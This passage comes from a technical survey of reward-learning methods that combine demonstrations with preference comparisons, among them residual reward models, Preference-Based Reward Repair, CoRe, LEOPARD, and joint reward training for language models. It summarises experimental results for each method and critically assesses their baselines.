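Cao and colleagues found that the most useful partial prior helped with the first step of the task. Rewarding the gripper for approaching the object averaged 76.3% success across the five tasks, nearly as high as the 77.8% for the full hand-written reward. Rewarding only the object's approach to its target gave 69.9%, below the demonstration prior's 71.2%. An arm that has not yet reached the object can't move it, so a reward for moving it gives little early guidance.

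A residual reward model can recover even from a prior that points in the wrong direction, provided the agent's behaviour exposes the error. When the researchers reversed the sign of the hand-written reward, the arm still reached 100% on Door-unlock, though it learned more slowly than with preferences alone. The reversed reward is wrong everywhere, so almost every comparison contradicts it. Because the correction network receives r⁰ as an input, it can learn to lower the correction as the prior reward rises.

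A prior reward that is wrong in only one place can still be hard to repair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the residual method in a small grid world where the agent was meant to water every tomato. The prior mistakenly rewarded the agent for standing on a sprinkler square, which made the tomatoes look watered. The agent passed three tomatoes on its way to the sprinkler. Comparisons between its runs taught it to value those three squares, but it never explored the upper half of the grid, where there were other tomatoes. They suspect that the method worked well on the robot-arm tasks because those priors already led the agent towards the goal.

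Preference-Based Reward Repair also learns a correction to a fixed reward, but it compares the agent's runs with runs from a separate reference policy. If the original reward already ranks a pair the same way the person does, training penalises any correction to either run. If the ranking is wrong, training penalises only corrections to the preferred run, which encourages the model to lower the reward of the other one. Unexplored places therefore keep their original reward, so the agent still has a reason to try them.

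The method matched or beat every alternative in all four environments, which were the tomatoes, traffic, insulin dosing and pandemic restrictions. In three of the four, the residual method still did worse when given the same penalties, so the reference runs mattered too. A program answered all the comparisons, 361 per round in the smallest tests and 6,241 in the largest.

In three of these environments, the reference policy came from imitating recorded behaviour, such as a few runs by a model of human driving. The demonstrations thus provided runs for comparison rather than a prior reward, much as DemPref's iterated correction keeps a demonstration among the options. This seems a better use of narrow demonstrations, because comparison with the expert's run can expose a loophole without relying on a learned reward far from the expert's path. The method also worked with a randomly initialised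 reference policy, so the reference runs need not be good.

### Priors written by language models

A language model can write a prior without demonstrations or much effort from a designer, but it can make mistakes. In the revised paper, the reward for a simulated walking task penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, although neither is wrong in that task. Its speed bonus was also nearly flat at low speeds, so an agent that had barely started to move got useful guidance about its posture but almost none about walking.

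*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) updates the written part of the reward as preferences arrive. A language model proposes four reward programs at a time, and the system keeps the one that matches the most preference labels. A network learns the remaining correction from the same labels, which come from a model that compares videos. Each part can contribute between −0.5 and 0.5 per step, so the correction can always offset the written reward.

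CoRe outperformed earlier automated methods on ten simulated manipulation tasks and also worked on real ones. Choosing programs by preference addresses problems that would be missed by checking only task success, such as a robot driving in a nail with the handle of the hammer. The method uses no demonstrations, but the same idea could apply to a reward learned from them. If preference answers repeatedly contradict that reward, relearning it may be better than continuing to correct it.

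### Tests with people and robots

Cao and colleagues also tested the residual model with human answers, using five volunteers and a budget of 400 queries. It learned faster than PEBBLE, but the prior reward was hand-written. The 2025 version of the paper describes an interface that displayed each clip's total reward for reference, so the answers may not have been independent judgements.

The tests on a physical Franka arm also used hand-written priors. The researchers trained the policies in simulation, with a program answering the preference queries, then transferred them to the arm. On the hardest task, picking up a cube and carrying it to a target, the residual model reached 95% success after 800,000 training steps in the 2025 version, while PEBBLE never succeeded.

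These results support starting from a rough reward and correcting it. They provide no evidence about human demonstrations, because no experiment combined a person's demonstrations with a person's answers to preference queries.

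## LEOPARD and joint training: using both sources at the same time

A residual reward model freezes the reward learned from demonstrations and trains a correction to it using only comparisons. Other methods fit one reward to both sources throughout training. The person can still give the demonstrations first, but the reward model continues to train on them after comparisons are added.

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, train on demonstrations and preferences together in simulated control tasks, using a method called LEOPARD. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, do so mainly for language models. Both methods outperformed training in stages, although some of the staged baselines were weak. Both also treat a demonstration as better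 than the learner's own behaviour, which is wrong if the learner surpasses the demonstrator.

### Feedback as a choice

To fit one reward to several kinds of feedback, a designer needs a common way to score them. Jeon and colleagues propose reward-rational choice, which treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. It scores that choice with the Boltzmann model, whose denominator sums over those options.

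The designer has to specify the options the person chooses from and the trajectory each one stands for. If a person switches a robot off, the options are to press the button or do nothing. Pressing it stands for the run so far followed by the robot standing still, and doing nothing stands for the run the robot was about to complete, so switching off is a comparison between those two trajectories. In a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have produced.

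The set of options for a demonstration is far too large to sum over with a neural reward. Cliff Walking, a small grid game used to test LEOPARD, allows four moves at each of 250 steps, so there are more than 10¹⁵⁰ possible sequences. With weighted features, a program can sample some trajectories, calculate their features once and reuse them for every candidate w, as INQUIRE does. A neural reward has no fixed features to reuse, so the program has to rerun the network on every sampled trajectory after each training update. A random sample would also contain few good trajectories, which contribute most to the sum once the reward is roughly right.

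### What to rank a demonstration above

One way around the problem is to rank the demonstration above a much smaller set of trajectories. LEOPARD uses the agent's own runs, which are all physically possible and take no extra work to collect, because the agent has to practise anyway.

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) uses deformed copies of the demonstration instead. The method adds random noise to the recorded path and spreads each nudge over neighbouring time steps, so the copy is still a smooth motion. If a person carries a cup low across a table, some copies rise a little and others drift sideways, and the reward network learns to score the original above all of them. This requires no practice runs. Brown and colleagues object that it discards the information that the demonstration is also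 better than most distant trajectories. The method also works only where a small change to a trajectory gives another possible trajectory. Adding noise to a video of a game would usually produce frames that the game could never show.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Daniel Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which ranks demonstrations against one another. The demonstrations vary in quality, and all of them may be poor. T-REX turns their ranking into comparisons between parts of them, so the reward model can extend the trend from worse to better beyond the best demonstration. On two simulated running tasks, Half Cheetah and Hopper, the learned policies did significantly better than the demonstrations at every quality level tested.

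| Method | What it ranks a demonstration above | When the ranking is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD | The agent's runs | The agent has done better than the demonstrator |
| Mehta and Losey | Slightly deformed copies of the demonstration | A small change would have improved the demonstration |
| T-REX | Demonstrations with a lower rank | The person ranked the demonstrations wrongly |

None of these rankings gives much information about how the remaining trajectories compare with one another. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (2022), which also trains one reward on rankings from both sources, points out that preferences can provide a full order, which even unlimited expert data can't.

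### Mehta and Losey's test with people

Mehta and Losey add up the losses for demonstrations, comparisons and corrections, where a correction means that the person pushes the robot arm during part of its motion. They retrain three reward networks on all the feedback so far each time they receive a new piece. The robot can also use disagreement between the networks to choose its comparisons by information gain.

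In their user study, 15 people taught a real Franka arm one of three tasks, such as carrying a cup close to the table. Each person gave the joint method two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences. They also gave a version of the Atari method two demonstrations and four preferences, and gave each of two imitation methods six demonstrations. The joint method lost significantly less reward than the Atari method on all three tasks, and participants rated it as a better learner.

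This is one of the few tests in which the same people supplied both demonstrations and preferences for a neural reward. But it can't show how well the two work together without corrections, and the simulations suggest that corrections were important. With six pieces of simulated feedback, corrections alone led to better behaviour than demonstrations and preferences combined. The Atari method was also at a disadvantage because it was designed for thousands of labels and has to train a policy by trial and error, while the joint method used a motion planner.

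### How LEOPARD scores an order

LEOPARD represents feedback as partial orders. A partial order is a set of statements that one trajectory is worse than another, and it doesn't have to cover every pair. For each trajectory τ in the order, LEOPARD calculates the probability of choosing τ from a set containing τ and everything ranked below it:

P(τ) = exp(β R(τ)) / (exp(β R(τ)) + Σ exp(β R(τ′))), with the sum over all τ′ ranked below τ

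It then multiplies these probabilities. Suppose a person gives two demonstrations, D₁ and D₂, and says that D₁ is better, and the agent has made one run, A. The reward model currently gives D₁ a reward of 2, D₂ a reward of 1 and A a reward of 0, and β = 1.

- D₁ has D₂ and A below it, so its probability is e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.67.
- D₂ has only A below it, so its probability is e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.73.
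- A has nothing below it, so its probability is 1.

The product is 0.49. If the person hadn't ranked the demonstrations, D₁ would have only A below it, and the product would be 0.88 × 0.73 = 0.64. A comparison is a partial order with one statement, so the product reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. The person can also give negative demonstrations, which show what not to do, and LEOPARD normally ranks these below the agent's runs.

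LEOPARD uses a separate factor for each demonstration, so training raises the reward of a low-rated demonstration even when another is rated highly. Brown and colleagues consider a simpler formula that uses only the probability of choosing any demonstration from the whole pool. If the rewards are 5 for D₁, −1 for D₂ and 0 for the agent's run A, this probability is 0.99, so training would barely change the model even though D₂ has a lower reward than A. That is harmful if the agent has to pass through behaviour like D₂ to reach behaviour like D₁, because its reward falls as soon as it starts to improve. LEOPARD gives D₂ a probability of only 0.27, so training raises D₂'s reward.

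If the product over all the feedback exceeds one half, the model must rank every stated pair correctly, because a single wrong pair would bring the product to one half or lower. This guarantee will rarely apply in practice, because real answers are often inconsistent, and a pair that people have answered both ways contributes a factor of at most one quarter.

### The training loop

Training starts with the agent acting at random, which supplies the first runs. LEOPARD then repeats these steps eight times:

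1. It collects preferences between short fragments of the agent's behaviour, with a bias towards the newest runs.
2. It trains the reward model on the demonstrations, all the comparisons so far and the agent's accumulated runs.
3. It trains the agent on the new reward and adds the resulting runs to the pool.

Step 2 ends when the loss has roughly levelled off. The deep IRL baseline can't stop this way because its loss has no lower limit. Its reward model can always reduce the loss by pushing the rewards of the expert and the agent further apart, so the designer has to choose how long to train it. LEOPARD also penalises sudden changes in reward from one step to the next, which makes the reward easier for the agent to follow.

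### Tests against staged training

The researchers tested LEOPARD on Cliff Walking, Lunar Lander and two simulated running tasks, Half Cheetah and Ant, with 16 random seeds for each condition. They took demonstrations from agents trained on the true reward and generated answers to the comparisons with a noisy formula based on that reward. They first found how much of one kind of feedback LEOPARD needed to do moderately well, then gave every method half that number of demonstrations and half that number of comparisons.

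One baseline learned a reward from demonstrations by deep IRL and then continued training it on preferences. The other was the method from *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* (Taranovic, Kupcsik and colleagues, 2023). Like the adversarial IRL that Cao and colleagues used, it rewards the agent for behaviour that a discriminator network can't distinguish from the expert's.

Adding comparisons to a discriminator is awkward because the discriminator's reward depends on what the agent currently does. Suppose the expert turns left 60% of the time and the agent turns left 90% of the time. A perfect discriminator gives turning left a reward of log(0.6 / 0.9) = −0.41 and turning right a reward of log(0.4 / 0.1) = 1.39. These rewards move the agent back towards the expert's proportions, but a person who prefers left will still prefer it whatever the agent does. Taranovic and colleagues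 therefore designed a preference loss that works with the changing reward.

The table gives the final true reward, using each baseline's best setting. The last column comes from a separate test in which IRL received the full number of demonstrations and no comparisons.

| Task | LEOPARD | IRL, then preferences | Adversarial imitation with preferences | IRL, demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
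| Half Cheetah | 5,650 | 1,540 | 25 | 1,790 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 | 1 | −172 | 849 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −1,720 | −684 | −159 |
| Ant | 2,630 | −766 | 150 | 1,780 |

LEOPARD beat both combined baselines by a wide margin on every task. IRL with demonstrations alone also beat the two-stage baseline on every task, by an enormous margin on three of them. Replacing half of the demonstrations with a second stage of preference training made the results worse, much like the fine-tuning failure that led Cao and colleagues to freeze the demonstration reward. LEOPARD's large margin therefore partly reflects how badly this two-stage baseline failed. Compared with IRL on demonstrations alone, LEOPARD was far ahead only on Half Cheetah. Its lead on Ant was less certain, and it was about level on Lunar Lander and scored lower on Cliff Walking.

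LEOPARD also received a ranking of the demonstrations, which the baselines couldn't use. Brown and colleagues also simplified adversarial imitation with preferences by leaving out its initial exploration and its rule for choosing questions. On Cliff Walking, they excluded runs with extremely low scores from the averages, which removed 2 of LEOPARD's 16 runs and 7 of the 16 runs behind the two-stage baseline's score, but none for IRL alone.

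### Which mix of feedback worked best

The researchers then varied the feedback that LEOPARD received and kept the total budget roughly constant:

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Demonstrations and preferences | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Demonstrations and negative demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
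| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Demonstrations alone did best on Lunar Lander and Ant, while demonstrations plus preferences did best on Half Cheetah. On Cliff Walking, Brown and colleagues describe the full mixture as the best, but positive and negative demonstrations scored highest in their results. Many of the gaps could be noise. On Half Cheetah, for example, the combination led demonstrations alone by 630 points, with standard errors of 386 and 555.

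The results show more clearly how many comparisons demonstrations can replace. With half the comparisons and half the demonstrations, LEOPARD had a higher average score on all four tasks than with the full number of comparisons and no demonstrations. The difference was decisive on Cliff Walking, where each step costs one point, a fall costs 100 and staying at the goal earns five points per step. With comparisons alone, LEOPARD scored −252, about what an agent gets by avoiding the edge for 250 steps without ever reaching the goal. As in Montezuma's Revenge, comparisons of the agent's own play helped little without demonstrations of where to go.

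Negative demonstrations lowered the scores on both running tasks, partly because they replaced some of the other feedback. They also came from agents trained to get the lowest possible score, whose behaviour may have little in common with the mistakes of an agent that is trying to succeed.

Human demonstrations could change the ranking of the methods as well as their scores. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents with different versions of adversarial imitation, using both artificial and human demonstrations. They found that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, and that methods developed only on artificial demonstrations may perform badly with human ones.

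### When the agent overtakes the demonstrator

LEOPARD ranks demonstrations above the agent's future trajectories as well as its past ones. Suppose a demonstrator runs at 5 metres per second, and the agent has run at 4 and now reaches 6. A person comparing the agent's two attempts prefers the faster one, and LEOPARD ranks the demonstration above both. A reward that peaks at 5 fits all these rankings, so the agent learns to slow down.

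Comparisons can counteract this if the agent has also run at speed 5 and the person prefers a fragment at speed 6. The reward model then receives contradictory evidence about the two speeds, and the outcome depends on the amount of each kind of feedback and the β assigned to each. Demonstrations might therefore help most early in training and hinder the agent later, as the imitation penalty did in the Atari game Enduro.

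The LEOPARD tests were unlikely to reveal this problem because the demonstrations came from the best of several agents trained on the true reward, which left the learner little room to outperform them. Brown and colleagues did encounter the same problem with negative demonstrations. On Cliff Walking, an untrained agent can be as bad as a negative demonstration, so they dropped the statement that the agent's runs are better than the negative demonstrations.

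A designer could relax the positive ranking in a similar way, by ranking demonstrations only above the agent's early play, as the automatic labels in the Atari work did, or by lowering the demonstrations' β as the agent improves. A more direct remedy is to ask the person to compare a demonstration with one of the agent's latest runs, and to drop the assumed ranking if the person prefers the agent's run. LEOPARD could use that answer without changing its formula.

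### Why stages lose information in language models

In the usual staged training of language models, example answers train the policy by imitation, and only comparisons train the reward. Reinforcement learning then increases that reward, while a penalty keeps the policy close to the imitation model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) still describes this as the standard pipeline, but argues that examples should train the reward too, because a model that only copies answers can drift into situations the examples don't cover, where a reward could still guide it.

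Li and colleagues train one reward R on both sources by maximising

w₁ × log P(example answers | π_R) + log P(comparisons | R)

The number w₁ sets the weight of the examples. The second term uses the Bradley–Terry formula. In the first, π_R is the policy that would be best under R, allowing for a penalty of strength c for moving away from the starting model π₀. It gives an answer y the probability

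π_R(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / c)

This is the Boltzmann model of a demonstration again, with 1/c as the rationality coefficient and extra weight for answers that were already likely under the starting model. Its denominator sums over every possible answer. Li and colleagues avoid calculating it by alternating between updates to the policy and the reward. They improve the policy on the current reward and have it answer the prompt from a demonstration. They then raise the reward of the demonstrated answer and lower the reward of the policy's own answer, while also fitting the comparisons.

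They show what staged training loses with a prompt that has two equally good answers, A and B. Suppose 100 demonstrations split evenly between the answers, but A wins 6 of 10 comparisons by chance. After imitation, the model gives A half of the time. The reward model then learns odds of 6 to 4 in favour of A. With c = 1, reinforcement learning multiplies the model's even odds by these, so A rises to 60%. Joint training pools the 100 demonstrations with the 10 comparisons, and 56 of those 110 favour A, so the model gives A 51% of the time.

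A stronger penalty would also work in this case, since the staged method also gives A 51% when c = 10. But suppose instead that the examples split 6 to 4 and 100 comparisons split evenly. The reward model then learns that A and B are equally good, so reinforcement learning leaves the imitation model's 60% unchanged, whatever the value of c. Joint training again gives 51%, because the comparisons can outweigh a small and unrepresentative set of examples.

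### Results for language models

Li and colleagues ran their smaller tests on Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using a dataset of comparisons between AI answers about helpfulness and harmlessness. The "demonstrations" were 10,000 answers that had won their comparisons, so people had selected them but not written them. A separate reward model graded the results. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the average scores over three trials were:

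| Method | 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Staged training with reinforcement learning | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Joint training | 1.17 | 1.19 |

DPO trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Joint training did better with 5,000 comparisons than staged training with 10,000, so using the examples to train the reward at least halved the comparisons needed in this test. Doubling the comparisons then barely improved the results.

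The larger test started from a version of Mistral-7B that had already been trained to imitate examples, and used 208,000 example answers and 61,100 comparisons. Joint training averaged 64.8% on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, compared with 63.2% for DPO and 59.5% for the starting model. These benchmarks don't measure whether people prefer the answers.

Some of the 1.6-point lead over DPO may not come from the reward. The researchers' hardware couldn't run their usual reinforcement learning method at this size, so the joint method generated new answers, scored them with its reward model and applied DPO to the best and worst. The DPO baseline learned only from the fixed comparisons, and Zeng, Viano and colleagues identify this lack of fresh answers as a general weakness of DPO. A simpler variant, which adds the imitation loss to DPO and has no separate reward model,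 reached 64.3%. Continuing to train on the examples during the preference stage was therefore enough to get most of the gain.

Testing the reward models themselves gives more direct evidence. On RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, adding the examples raised average accuracy from 71.2% to 72.6%. The entire gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy barely changed on safety and fell slightly on the two chat categories.

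Li and colleagues also tested their method on three simulated running tasks, where the reason for the gain is easier to see. All the comparisons were between poor and middling runs, while the demonstrations were good. On Hopper, the preferred runs averaged 3,025 points and the demonstrations 3,560. Staged training started from a policy that imitated the demonstrations, but its reward model had not been trained on behaviour that good, and reinforcement learning failed to improve the policy. Joint training started from a random policy and outperformed staged training on all three tasks. A reward model needs examples of good behaviour to guide an agent through it, and comparisons of the agent's own runs can't provide them until the agent is already good.

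The language-model methods share LEOPARD's assumption about the demonstrator, since they lower the reward of the model's own answer even if it is better than the example. Zeng, Viano and colleagues consider this reasonable when the examples are high quality. Among the settings Li and colleagues tried for the simpler variant of joint training, the best gave the examples very little weight. Its benchmark average rose from 63.5% to 64.3% as they reduced w₁ from 0.01 to 0.0001, while DPO, which corresponds to a weight of zero, scored 63.2%. However, they chose the best setting using the same benchmarks that they report.
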